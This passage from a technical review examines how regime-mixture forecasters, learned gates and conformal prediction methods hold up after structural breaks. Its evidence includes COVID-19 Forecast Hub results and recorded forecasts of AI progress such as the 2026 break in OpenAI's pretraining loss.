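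Some matches will also occur by chance. Suppose a gate changes abruptly ten times in seven years, and an analyst counts any change within a month of one of twelve notable events as a match. If the periods around the events don't overlap, they cover 24 of the 84 months, so about three changes would match an event even if their timing were random. A stronger test would fix the list of events beforehand, measure the delay for each one and count the equally sharp changes that had no event nearby.

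### Gates driven by volatility, confidence and past errors

Other models from 2026 give their gates different information. The model in *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (Ye, 2026) forecasts how volatile each of 1,027 US stocks will be over the next five days. A base network makes a first forecast from the stock's own price history, and four experts learn corrections to it. The gate that weights the corrections also receives two explicit measures of the current regime, the recent volatility of the whole market and the part of each stock's volatility that the market doesn't explain.

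Ye compared this model with a single network of about the same size, using 30 quarterly test periods from 2018 to 2025 and 30 seeds. The main measure, the daily rank correlation between forecast and actual volatility across stocks, averaged 0.5469 for the gated model and 0.5421 for the single network. Removing the two volatility measures from the gate lowered the correlation by only 0.0004, less than the typical difference between seeds. Most of the gain therefore came from learning corrections to a fixed base forecast, not from knowing the regime. The gate weighted the four experts almost equally, with the largest weight averaging close to one quarter, partly because the training included a load-balancing penalty.

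Where the volatility measures entered the model mattered more. When Ye fed them directly into the single network, the correlation fell by 0.0043 and all 30 training runs produced unacceptably large volatility errors on the test data, but no run did when the measures were in the gate. This supports using regime information only to adjust weights, at least in small networks, because a gate with nearly equal weights limits the damage from unusual inputs.

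Ye also tested calibration by turning the volatility forecasts into daily loss thresholds that returns should breach 5% of the time. A test of the breach rate rejected the gated model's thresholds for 26.7% of stocks and the single network's for 30.3%. Perfectly calibrated thresholds would be rejected for about 5% of stocks. The sample includes only stocks that were still listed at the end, which leaves out companies that failed and probably makes every model's thresholds look safer than they were.

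The rejection rate was 11.9% on high-volatility days and 22.9% on low-volatility days. This does not establish that the thresholds were more reliable in turbulence, because the test detects fewer errors when it has fewer days. Splitting the days by volatility also does not isolate those just after a shift, since most turbulent days come well after a turbulent period begins and well before it ends.

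One of Ye's tests directly measures performance around regime changes. Within ten days of a change, the gated model's advantage in rank correlation was 0.0031, compared with 0.0048 over the whole sample and 0.0322 from February to June 2020. These figures imply an advantage of about 0.0061 on all other days, so the model helped about half as much around changes as it did otherwise. But the windows include the days before each change and cover 826 of the 1,890 test days, too many to isolate the immediate aftermath. Rank correlation also measures only the ordering of stocks, and a model can order stocks correctly while understating the volatility of all of them.

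Aviv and colleagues show that MoGU's inverse-variance weights follow from treating the experts as independent noisy measurements of the same value. In a regime mixture, however, a component's weight should reflect how likely its regime is, regardless of its variance. If the calm-regime expert predicts a standard deviation of 1 and the turbulent-regime expert predicts 3, the calm expert gets 90% of the weight even when turbulence has begun. The mixture's 90% interval then covers only about 48% of turbulent outcomes. MoGU avoids this only if the calm expert has learned to raise its predicted variance in time.

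Aviv and colleagues compared MoGU with single experts, an ordinary gated mixture and a gated mixture whose experts also predict variances. MoGU had a smaller squared error than this last mixture in seven of eight comparisons. Its weights hardly varied on two of the four datasets for which they report weights. On ETTh1, each of three experts received about a third of the weight, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. They reasonably present this as evidence against collapse, but weights that barely vary also can't track a change of regime.

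The between-component variance, which should rise when the regime is uncertain, correlated only weakly with the size of MoGU's errors. The correlation was 0.03 to 0.14 on the four ETT datasets, compared with 0.11 to 0.31 for the average variance within the components. The paper reports coverage close to 90% on two datasets, but only after a conformal correction reset the interval widths using recent errors. It does not report the coverage of MoGU's uncorrected intervals or any results for the periods after shifts.

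*AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned gate with weights that keep adapting. It blends five weather models' temperature forecasts for India, up to three days ahead. A neural network, trained on data from 2019 to 2022 and then fixed, assigns weights by location and horizon. A second layer treats the network's blend as one more forecaster, scores 1,000 random combinations of the forecasters and gives more weight to those with the lowest total CRPS so far. The table gives the average CRPS for 2024 and 2025 in kelvins, where lower is better.

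| Method | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Learned gate plus adapting weights | 0.503 |
| Adapting weights only | 0.515 |
| Learned gate only | 0.541 |
| Best single weather model | 0.583 |
| Equal weights | 0.699 |

Adapting the weights helped more than learning them in advance, and doing both was best. Equal weights did badly because three of the five weather models had errors above 1 kelvin. In Geweke and Amisano's test on share returns, equal weights came close to the optimum, but only after poor models had been dropped.

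Dhanuka and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the adapting weights can fall behind the best fixed combination chosen in hindsight. With N forecasters, T periods and outcomes within a range of width R, the total excess CRPS is at most

R(N − 1)/2 × log T, plus a constant

The guarantee is loose over two years. With five forecasters and a temperature range of 50 kelvins, it allows an average excess of 0.9 kelvins a day even without the constant, which is more than the method's whole error. The comparison with a fixed combination is also a weak standard when conditions change, because the best combination may change after a break. Like ordinary Bayesian averaging, the second layer never discounts old errors, so it can be slow to adapt after a long stable period.

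The paper reports no coverage or PIT values. The full method beat the best single model on cold, normal and hot days, but the paper sorts days by the temperature that occurred, so this comparison doesn't test calibration. The paper also doesn't track the scores after a change in the weather models' relative accuracy, which is when adapting weights should matter most.

### What an average score can hide

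The Nasdaq test period in *DeRegiME* has about 1,760 trading days and includes the crash of early 2020, when prices fell for 23 trading days. A one-point advantage in log score on each of those 23 days would raise the average by 0.013, which is DeRegiME's entire average gain on that dataset. The same gain could equally come from a tiny advantage on every day outside the crash and none during it.

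A good average score can hide a serious failure. Suppose a test has 2,000 steps and four breaks, and a gated model scores 1 point per step worse than a plain one in the 20 steps after each break but 0.10 points per step better everywhere else. Its average advantage is still 0.056, almost the same as DeRegiME's 0.061, but in those 20 steps it gives the outcomes only about 37% of the density that the plain model does. DeRegiME's published scores also average over all 24 steps ahead, so they mix forecasts made before a break with forecasts made after it.

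Many benchmark series change regime on a regular schedule. DeRegiME's weights followed recurring demand cycles in the traffic data and rose and fell with the temperature on one of the transformer datasets. A gate can learn such patterns because the input window shows the current point in the cycle, but the window has no comparable information about when an unscheduled break will occur. DeRegiME's two smallest gains in points were on exchange rates and the Nasdaq index, whose regimes follow no schedule. With three seeds and ten datasets this may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that gains on cyclical data carry over to unscheduled breaks.

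It is hard to tell how often researchers test calibration after shifts. Sun and colleagues classify several dozen mixture-of-experts models for time series by the design of their gates and experts, but this does not show how developers tested the models. They find that most of these models train once and cannot adapt after deployment, which suggests that tests of calibration after shifts are needed. A few gates carry information forward in time. One treats the best expert as the hidden state of a Markov process and uses observed losses to update each expert's probability of being the best, much as Hamilton's filter does.

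None of the papers on the four models reports coverage or PIT values for the period just after a shift, and only Ye's paper scores forecasts around shifts. Measuring that coverage would require data from many separate shifts. A thousand stocks that all became volatile in March 2020 would not be enough, because they share a single shift.

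## Tests of intervals corrected from past errors

Conformal prediction corrects a forecaster's intervals without changing the forecaster. It records the sizes of past errors and makes the next interval wide enough to have contained the required share of them, regardless of the model's forecast distribution. It works equally well with a switching model, a learned gate or a forecast with no regimes. But it normally gives only an interval at one chosen level, so it can't correct the mixture weights or the rest of the forecast distribution.

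### Split conformal prediction and why a break voids its guarantee

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, fits the forecaster on one part of the data and measures its errors on another part, the calibration set. If the calibration set gives 99 absolute errors, the 90% interval for the next outcome is the point forecast plus or minus the 90th smallest error. If the next error behaves like the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so the interval has a 90% probability of covering the outcome.

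This argument holds for any forecaster and any distribution of errors, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. A structural break violates this because the errors after it usually differ in size from those before. In the earlier example where the standard deviation jumps from 1 to 3, a conformal interval based on old errors would match the old model's interval and so cover only 42% of outcomes.

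Split conformal intervals can cover too few outcomes after a break even when some of the calibration errors come from the new regime. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* simulates a series whose level jumps by four standard deviations and whose noise nearly doubles late in the calibration period, so that a fifth of the calibration errors come from the new regime. The intervals covered only 52% of later outcomes. The new errors made up most of the largest fifth of the calibration errors, so the 90th percentile of all calibration errors was close to the median of the new ones, and about half of later errors exceeded it.

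Real breaks have caused similar failures. Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement in October 2021. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, found that a 90% interval set before the change and held fixed covered 51.5% of the next 400 days. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) reports a smaller drop for forecasts of university intake in Vietnam. Its 90% intervals, calibrated on 2024 data, covered 89.3% of outcomes that year and 74.6% in 2025, after regulations changed.

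### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, adjusts the interval after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target error rate α with a working rate α_t. The interval at time t uses the (1 − α_t) quantile of past errors, and the working rate then changes to

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size.

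With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and each covered outcome raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel if one interval in ten misses. Starting from 0.1, the working rate falls to 0.001 after 11 consecutive misses and to −0.008 after 12. A negative rate would require more than 100% coverage, so the method issues an infinite interval, which always covers the outcome. The interval stays infinite for at least eight forecasts while the rate climbs back to zero.

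This correction helps when a series enters a regime that the model doesn't include. In the earlier example of a shift to a mean of 6, the mixture kept forecasting about 2, so its 90% intervals at first covered fewer than 1% of outcomes. Each miss lowers the working rate and adds a large error to the record. The interval starts to reach the size of the new errors after about six misses if the record holds 100 old errors, and after about 11 if it holds 1,000. Once new errors dominate the record, the interval runs from about −3.3 to 7.3. It has the right coverage but is crude, because it is still centred on the wrong forecast.

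### What the long-run guarantee allows

Gibbs and Candès prove that ACI's average miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes. The working rate can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ, so its upward and downward steps must nearly balance, and they balance only if the share of misses is close to α. Over T forecasts, the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT)

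where α_1 is the starting rate. With a starting rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, this is 91/T. The limit is 0.9 percentage points over 10,000 forecasts and 9 points over 1,000, but over 100 forecasts it is 91 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

The guarantee also does not cover which forecasts miss. Suppose the same break in variance occurs while ACI uses a fixed record of 1,000 errors from the calm regime. On an average path, the working rate takes about 27 forecasts to fall from 0.1 to zero, and about 13 of them miss. From then on, nearly two thirds of the intervals are infinite, and the finite ones miss more than a quarter of the time. The long-run miss rate is 10%, although no single interval has a 10% chance of missing. Adding new errors to the record reduces this problem, but slowly if the record is long. Gibbs and Candès used the last 1,250 trading days in their stock-market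 tests.

They also analyse data from a hidden Markov chain, the structure behind Hamilton's model. The overall miss rate is still correct, but within a regime it can stay above or below the target because the working rate takes time to adjust after each switch. A larger step size speeds up the adjustment but makes the width of the intervals less stable. If the best working rate differs by 0.1 between two regimes that switch with probability 0.02 per period, the step size that minimises their upper bound on the error is about 0.063. At that step size, two misses in a row can make the interval infinite. Even then, if coverage responds one for one to the working rate, the theory allows a typical gap of 25 percentage points between an interval's actual coverage and its target.

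In tests on stock volatility, intervals corrected from past errors kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while fixed conformal intervals did not. However, the tests measured coverage over 500-day windows, which are too long to show what happened in the first weeks of the crisis. Coverage was also much steadier when each error was divided by the model's own variance forecast than when the raw error was used. A regime mixture that widens its intervals promptly could therefore make the conformal correction easier, even if the mixture's stated probabilities are wrong.

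Aggregated ACI (AgACI) runs several versions of ACI with different step sizes and combines their intervals, usually giving more weight to versions that have performed well, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a single step size. The proof for ACI does not automatically carry over, because it adds up the steps of one working rate, and an average of several rates doesn't follow the same update rule.

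### Separate error records for each regime

ACI reacts only after misses, but a switching model may give some warning of a change. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, use such a model's regime probabilities to choose among several error records. Their method, CPTC, works as follows for a 90% interval:

1. Keep a separate record of errors and a separate working rate for each regime.
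2. Before each outcome, compute an interval for every regime from its own forecast, errors and working rate.
3. Take the smallest number of regimes whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, and issue the union of their intervals.
4. After the outcome, draw one regime at random according to the probabilities. Add the new error to that regime's record and update its working rate.

The union in step 3 makes CPTC respond more strongly than a mixture to uncertainty about the regime. In the two-regime example, the forecast of the first value after the break gives regime B a weight of only 0.02. CPTC would therefore use A's interval alone and cover 36% of outcomes, slightly fewer than the mixture's 41%. For the second value, B's weight is 0.16, and A's weight of 0.84 is too low for CPTC to use A's interval alone. The union of the two intervals runs from −1.64 to 3.64 and covers 95% of outcomes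 from B, compared with 72% for the mixture. The drawback is that in quiet periods, about one ordinary value in 21 is high enough to trigger the wider interval.

Sun and Yu tested CPTC with RED-SDS, a neural switching model that also learns how long regimes last. Two of their synthetic tests follow a ball bouncing between walls, one with noise in the observations and the other with noise in the motion. The two regimes are the ball's upward and downward motion. The third synthetic test has three regimes of random length. The real data include hourly electricity demand and the dances of honey bees, which alternate between left turns, right turns and waggles. The table compares RED-SDS's own 90% intervals with those from ACI and CPTC. For the bees, the last three columns give the area of a region.

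| Test | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, ACI | Coverage, CPTC | Width, uncorrected | Width, ACI | Width, CPTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, noisy observations | 16.9% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 1.60 | 3.85 | 3.71 |
| Ball, noisy motion | 13.2% | 89.4% | 90.5% | 1.37 | 2.27 | 1.76 |
| Three regimes | 93.0% | 89.9% | 95.0% | 2.08 | 6.40 | 2.45 |
| Electricity demand | 62.9% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 162.7 | 45.7 | 139.8 |
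| Bee dances | 84.9% | 86.3% | 92.6% | 0.25 | 4.79 | 0.79 |

The uncorrected coverage ranges from 13% to 93%, so a model that represents regimes explicitly can still produce very unreliable probabilities. On the three-regime system, its coverage was good on runs of 200 steps but fell to 68.5% on runs of 10,000 steps, while CPTC's was 90.1%.

The failures on the bouncing ball probably involve more than narrow intervals. If errors cluster around the centre of an interval, widening it from 1.37 to 1.76 can raise coverage from 13% to at most about 17%, yet CPTC reached 90% at that average width. The corrected intervals must therefore have had better centres or been wide when the errors were large. Sun and Yu computed the uncorrected intervals from 100 simulated paths of the model, and the simulated balls may have drifted out of step with the real one. The 17% and 13% are therefore not typical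 of switching models' overconfidence.

CPTC's advantage over plain ACI is also less clear than the paper suggests. Sun and Yu class any coverage below 90% as invalid, so on the three-regime system ACI fails with 89.9% and CPTC passes with 95.0%, although ACI is much closer to the target. Across all six tests, including road traffic, each method came closer to 90% on three. CPTC's intervals were narrower on five, often by a wide margin, but on electricity demand ACI's were only a third as wide as CPTC's. The electricity averages mix customers of very different sizes, so a few large customers may determine that result.

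The paper's charts show that ACI covers too much at night and too little when demand switches between night and day, while CPTC's coverage is steadier. The paper doesn't report coverage by regime or for the first few steps after a switch, figures that would test CPTC's advantage directly.

### Good coverage with the wrong regimes

Sun and Yu also ran CPTC on the synthetic data with the true regime labels, then with 20% and 50% of the labels wrong.

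| Test | Coverage, true labels | Coverage, half wrong | Width, true labels | Width, half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, noisy observations | 90.3% | 90.1% | 3.61 | 3.94 |
| Ball, noisy motion | 90.3% | 90.3% | 2.09 | 2.18 |
| Three regimes | 92.7% | 92.5% | 2.04 | 2.27 |

Coverage hardly changed, and the intervals became 4% to 11% wider. Sun and Yu present this as robustness, which is an advantage for users who only need intervals. But the ball has only two regimes, so a label that is wrong half the time gives no information about the regime, and CPTC still reached 90% coverage with such labels.

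This happens because each working rate adjusts until the intervals under its label miss about 10% of the time, whatever the label refers to. In the example of calm and turbulent periods, random labels would give both records the same mixture of errors, so both intervals would settle near the fixed ±2.37, which is too wide in calm periods and far too narrow in turbulent ones. Coverage of 90% after a conformal correction is therefore no evidence that the regimes or their probabilities are right.

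Interval width is only slightly better evidence about the regimes. Better labels gave narrower intervals within this experiment. In the main test with noisy motion, however, the average width was 1.76 with the model's estimated labels and 2.09 with the true labels, though the two runs may have differed in other ways. To check the regimes, an analyst has to score the regime probabilities or measure coverage in each regime.

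The theory behind CPTC has similar limits. Sun and Yu's proof of long-run coverage assumes that the frequencies of true and predicted regimes stabilize and that each predicted regime has one fixed best working rate, although they describe the coverage as free of assumptions about the data or the accuracy of the regime predictions. If the model gives a new regime an old label, that would violate the second assumption. Their proof that CPTC adapts faster than ACI applies only when the model correctly predicts the switch. They also note that CPTC converges slowly when switches are frequent or hard to predict, because each record fills slowly.

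### A deep switching model with one error record

*Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty* (December 2025) combines a switching model with ACI in a simpler way. Its model, DS³M, has a hidden regime that follows a Markov chain, a continuous hidden state and a neural network that summarises the past. The regimes affect only the point forecast. ACI or AgACI sets the interval's width from a single record of recent errors shared by all regimes, with step sizes of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. At the smallest step size, the interval would become infinite only after 1,112 misses in a row.

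The study applied the same correction to four other forecasters. The table gives the coverage of their corrected 90% intervals on a simulated chaotic system, monthly US unemployment, and breathing data from a patient with sleep apnoea.

| Forecaster | Lorenz system | US unemployment | Sleep apnoea |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS³M | 91.0% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| S4, a network for long sequences | 90.4% | 86.2% | 90.0% |
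| Recurrent network with dropout | 90.9% | 84.6% | 90.1% |
| Gaussian process | 89.3% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Break detector with a small network | 86.3% | 85.8% | 90.1% |

The study calls DS³M the best calibrated model because it had the highest coverage on all three datasets, but its coverage was the closest to 90% only on unemployment. Its median interval was about 30% wider than S4's on unemployment and four times as wide on the Lorenz system. Its clearest success was on the sleep data, where it had the narrowest intervals of the five models and nearly the same coverage as the others.

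Small differences in coverage may also be due to chance. Even a test on all 879 months of the unemployment series would have a standard error of one percentage point if misses were independent. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) derives how dependence over time changes this uncertainty for split conformal intervals. When misses cluster, as they tend to after breaks, coverage varies more than it would if they were independent.

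According to the study, its coverage guarantee is an average that need not hold within any regime, and its intervals adapt to a sudden shift after a short delay because they rely on a record of past errors. The study does not measure that delay. It describes a synthetic series with built-in breaks, but the table of results omits that series.

CPTC uses the regimes to set the interval's width, while the DS³M study uses them only to improve its centre. Both methods' intervals cover close to 90% of outcomes on average, as do those of most corrected forecasters without regimes in the same tests. The correction therefore explains most of the coverage in both studies. Only Sun and Yu report how often the switching model's intervals covered the outcome before correction, so only their study shows how much error the correction had to remove.

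### Attempts at coverage within regimes

A stronger guarantee would be 90% coverage under all conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) explains that, without assumptions about the distribution, exact coverage of this kind can make intervals too wide to be useful. Coverage within a few known groups is easier to achieve. But regimes are hidden, so a forecaster has only probabilities for which group an observation belongs to.

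*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration* tries to approximate such groups with a method called DRACP. It gives a past error more weight if the estimated regime probabilities at that time resemble today's, if the error is recent and if conditions were otherwise similar. An ACI-style controller then adjusts the working error rate. The paper proves that coverage within a regime r is at least

1 − α − c(δ + κ)/p_r

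where δ is the error in the estimated regime probabilities, κ measures how much the regimes overlap, p_r is the regime's share of the time and c is a constant. The allowed shortfall is ten times as large for a regime that occupies 5% of the time as for one that occupies half. More data can reduce δ but not κ, so regimes that look alike never get the full guarantee.

The regime weights made little difference to coverage. Across 48 economic and financial series, DRACP's one-step 90% intervals covered 89.0% of outcomes on average, compared with 88.4% for plain ACI and 78.1% for split conformal prediction. Removing the regime weights left the average gap between DRACP's coverage and 90% unchanged at 2.6 percentage points, whereas removing the controller raised it to 5.1. In a simulation that combined several kinds of change, coverage was between 89.8% and 89.9% for every number of regimes from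 one to six, and using one regime turns the regime weighting off.

Some evidence suggests that weighting past errors helps at the moment of a break. In charts of German and Romanian inflation during the 2021–23 surge, DRACP's intervals widened sooner than those of a method that adjusts only its working rate. However, the charts cover only two countries in one shared episode, and the weights for recency and similar conditions may have helped more than the regime weights. In the simulated break described earlier, adaptive methods covered about 90% of outcomes, but the test began 150 observations after the break, so it doesn't show how they perform at the break itself.

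All these corrections also need outcomes to arrive promptly. In forecasts twelve steps ahead, coverage fell to 84.2% for DRACP and to 82.2% and 78.6% for two other adaptive methods, because each outcome arrived only after eleven more forecasts. In the Vietnamese admissions data, all outcomes arrive together once a year, so ACI could not respond to the new regulations until the following year's forecasts.

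### The first forecasts after a break

Li distinguishes the next interval's chance of covering the outcome from the average coverage over a long period. A dispatcher bidding on the next delivery of electricity needs that chance to be 90%, whereas an auditor reviewing a finished quarter needs 10% of the quarter's intervals to have missed. ACI meets the auditor's need but not necessarily the dispatcher's. In Li's simulations of a shift of two standard deviations, its miss rate over the whole period converged to 10%, but after 5,000 forecasts the coverage of the next interval was still 7.8 percentage points away from 90% on average.

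If the date of the break is known in advance, the forecaster can discard all earlier errors and start a new record, but that record is short at first. The standard conformal rule gives an infinite 90% interval until there are nine new errors. Li instead uses a quantile that is finite after two errors, but its intervals are too narrow at first, with expected coverage of only about 77% with five errors and 83% with ten. The typical gap from 90% shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of errors, and Li proves that no method can improve on that rate in general.

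By the 50th forecast after a simulated shift of five standard deviations, restarting the record brought coverage within 3.5 points of 90% on average, compared with 8.1 points for plain ACI and 5.2 for the best of five adaptive methods. Restarting makes coverage worse when little has changed. Li restarted the record at each of 38 US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, and ten days later coverage of changes in Treasury yields was 12.8 points from the target, compared with 6.8 to 8.8 points for the five adaptive methods.

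Of nine real breaks with announced dates, only Australia's settlement change was large enough for a benefit from restarting ACI to show in the data. Even there, no method gave reliable intervals. At the 50th forecast after the change, the best method's interval would have covered only about 45% of the remaining days, against a target of 90%. The restarted record then held 49 errors from after the change, so the later errors must have been larger still, and knowing the date of the first change was not enough to make the intervals reliable.

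## Live forecasts during real breaks

Li applied each method to Australia's settlement change using data that already contained the break. Researchers who test on past data can adjust a method, even unintentionally, until it copes with breaks they know about. Recording a forecast before the outcome prevents this. Such forecasts exist for COVID-19 and for progress in artificial intelligence (AI), two fields with recent breaks, but they do not come from regime mixtures.

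### Interval coverage through the COVID-19 waves

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a University of Massachusetts laboratory launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week, teams submitted quantiles for cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. For most of this period, the Hub's main forecast, an ensemble, was the median of the teams' values at each quantile level.

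The start and peak of a COVID-19 wave are breaks in trend, though they don't last as long as most breaks in economic series. Periods of growth and decline recur, but new variants such as Delta and Omicron made each wave partly a new regime.

In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. Coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, the ensemble's intervals for states and territories covered fewer than half of outcomes even one week ahead. After repeated failures, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at every horizon.

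Nearly all teams had their best coverage at the low points between waves. Forecasts of a further rise were most common at the peaks.

Forecasts of deaths were more reliable than forecasts of cases. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks and looked separately at selected states during severe waves. The table gives the coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases and deaths.

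| Forecasts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Cases, all states and territories, November 2020, one week ahead | Below 50% |
| Deaths, all states, whole period | 90% |
| Deaths, waves in North Dakota and Florida | Below 80% |
| Deaths, waves in Louisiana and Michigan | 95% or more, with very wide intervals |

Low coverage during growth phases does not by itself prove that the forecasts were miscalibrated, because Lopez and colleagues identified those phases afterwards. In the earlier two-regime example, even the correct model's intervals covered only 41% of outcomes just after a break. But if a 95% interval misses half the time in more than a tenth of all weeks, it is miscalibrated, because those misses alone exceed 5% of all outcomes. The intervals for cases were also too narrow overall. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale, whereas the ensemble's 50%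 intervals for deaths covered 53%.

The difference between case and death forecasts probably comes from advance warning. Reported cases rise before deaths do, so a model of deaths can use them to anticipate a turn. Forecasters of cases had no comparably reliable signal. Learned gates also need an early signal to anticipate a turn.

Wide intervals helped even when the central forecast was poor. The Hub's baseline model predicted that cases would stay at their latest level, which is wrong whenever a wave is growing or shrinking. It still scored better than most teams in those phases, and Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider intervals. One team's forecasts, LNQ-ens1, had close to the intended coverage in every phase, but they ended in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

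Influenza forecasts had similar problems. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that, in the second season, the ensemble's 95% intervals for hospital admissions covered 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. While admissions rose quickly and peaked between October 2022 and January 2023, only one model had coverage above 80%, and it relied on human judgement.

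### Weights learned from the previous wave

The Hub also tested ensembles that gave more weight to teams with better records. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, computed team m's weight as

w_m = exp(−θ r_m) / Σ_j exp(−θ r_j)

Here r_m is the team's average error over the last 12 weeks relative to the baseline's. Ray and colleagues measured error with the weighted interval score, an approximation to the CRPS for forecasts given as quantiles. If θ is zero, all teams have equal weight, and a large θ concentrates the weight on the best recent performers. They re-estimated θ every week and included only the ten best teams.

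Weighted ensembles beat unweighted ones for cases and deaths from July 2020 to April 2021, while Ray and colleagues were still comparing designs. They then fixed the design and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The weighted ensembles remained better for deaths but were worse for cases. In a parallel test on European countries, the weighted ensembles were worse than the unweighted median for both cases and deaths.

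The weighted ensemble gave two models more weight just as their case forecasts were getting worse. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. In the Omicron wave, JHUAPL-Bucky was one of the few models to predict the initial rise, but it overshot near the peak.

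For example, suppose forecasters A and B are equally accurate for four weeks. A's error is then half of B's during eight weeks of growth and twice B's after the peak. If weights depend on the average ratio of A's error to B's over the past 12 weeks, A keeps the larger weight until four weeks after the peak. The real delay can be longer, because nobody can score a four-week forecast made at the peak until four weeks later.

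Any weights learned from the previous regime have this problem if a break changes which component is best. Forgetting and fixed share shorten the delay, but they still need outcomes from the new regime before they can respond. For deaths, the best teams stayed good from one phase to the next, so their past scores remained a useful guide.

Ray and colleagues calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight and found only a weak relationship between one week's weights and the next's. They think the most promising approach is to let the weights depend on conditions such as the recent trend in cases, which would make the ensemble a kind of learned gate. Learning those weights would require records from several waves, and a new variant may still behave differently.

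Limiting the largest weight was a simpler remedy. In January 2022, Ray and colleagues tested several limits on past forecasts and found that a maximum of 0.2 or 0.3 per team greatly improved case forecasts, mostly near the peaks. The Hub adopted a limit of 0.3 for its weighted forecasts. However, it chose this limit after seeing the outcomes, and lower limits slightly reduced the coverage of the 95% intervals.

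These ensembles differ from regime mixtures in two ways. Each component is a team's complete forecast, meant to apply in every phase, so its weight is not the probability of a regime. The Hub also combined forecasts at each quantile level instead of averaging their probabilities. If two teams issue normal forecasts with standard deviation 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 4, averaging their quantiles gives a 90% interval from 0.4 to 3.6, the same width as either team's own. An equal mixture gives −1.3 to 5.3, because it includes the disagreement between the teams.

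A mixture might therefore have covered more outcomes at the start of a wave, when only a few teams predicted growth. Ray and colleagues note this advantage but warn that extreme forecasts would affect a mixture more. This was a risk for the Hub because teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong numbers due to software errors or faulty data.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Recorded forecasts of AI progress are a different test, because a faster trend may have no precedent in the data. The research group Epoch AI compared survey forecasts for 2025 with actual results on five benchmarks.

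It judged the median forecast right or fairly close on four of them and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI later revised the result on another of the four, a test of simple computer tasks, to 72.6%. The forecast was 60%.

These comparisons use only median forecasts, so they can show bias but not whether the forecasters' intervals were too narrow. The five results are also not independent. If one acceleration raised several benchmark scores, underestimating all of them would be closer to one mistake than to several separate ones.

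The clearest recent break in an AI time series is in pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The loss is the average negative log score of its predictions. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

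METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to these figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The second line implies a fall of about 0.12 in nine months, more than in the previous four years. A forecaster who extended the old line from February would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 over the same nine months.

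The cause of the break matters for forecasting because some causes would speed up progress only temporarily. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rapid improvement could end once the company catches up. The break could also be partly a measurement artefact. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord and considers it unlikely but possible, since the test sample is small.

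Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's attempt to explain why the loss data depart from their trend while two indices of AI capability do not. Part of the reason may be that loss leaves out later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

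### One trend or two

Capability measures had an earlier break, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including a single straight line, a line with a break and several smooth accelerating curves, on four measures. It fitted each curve to early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

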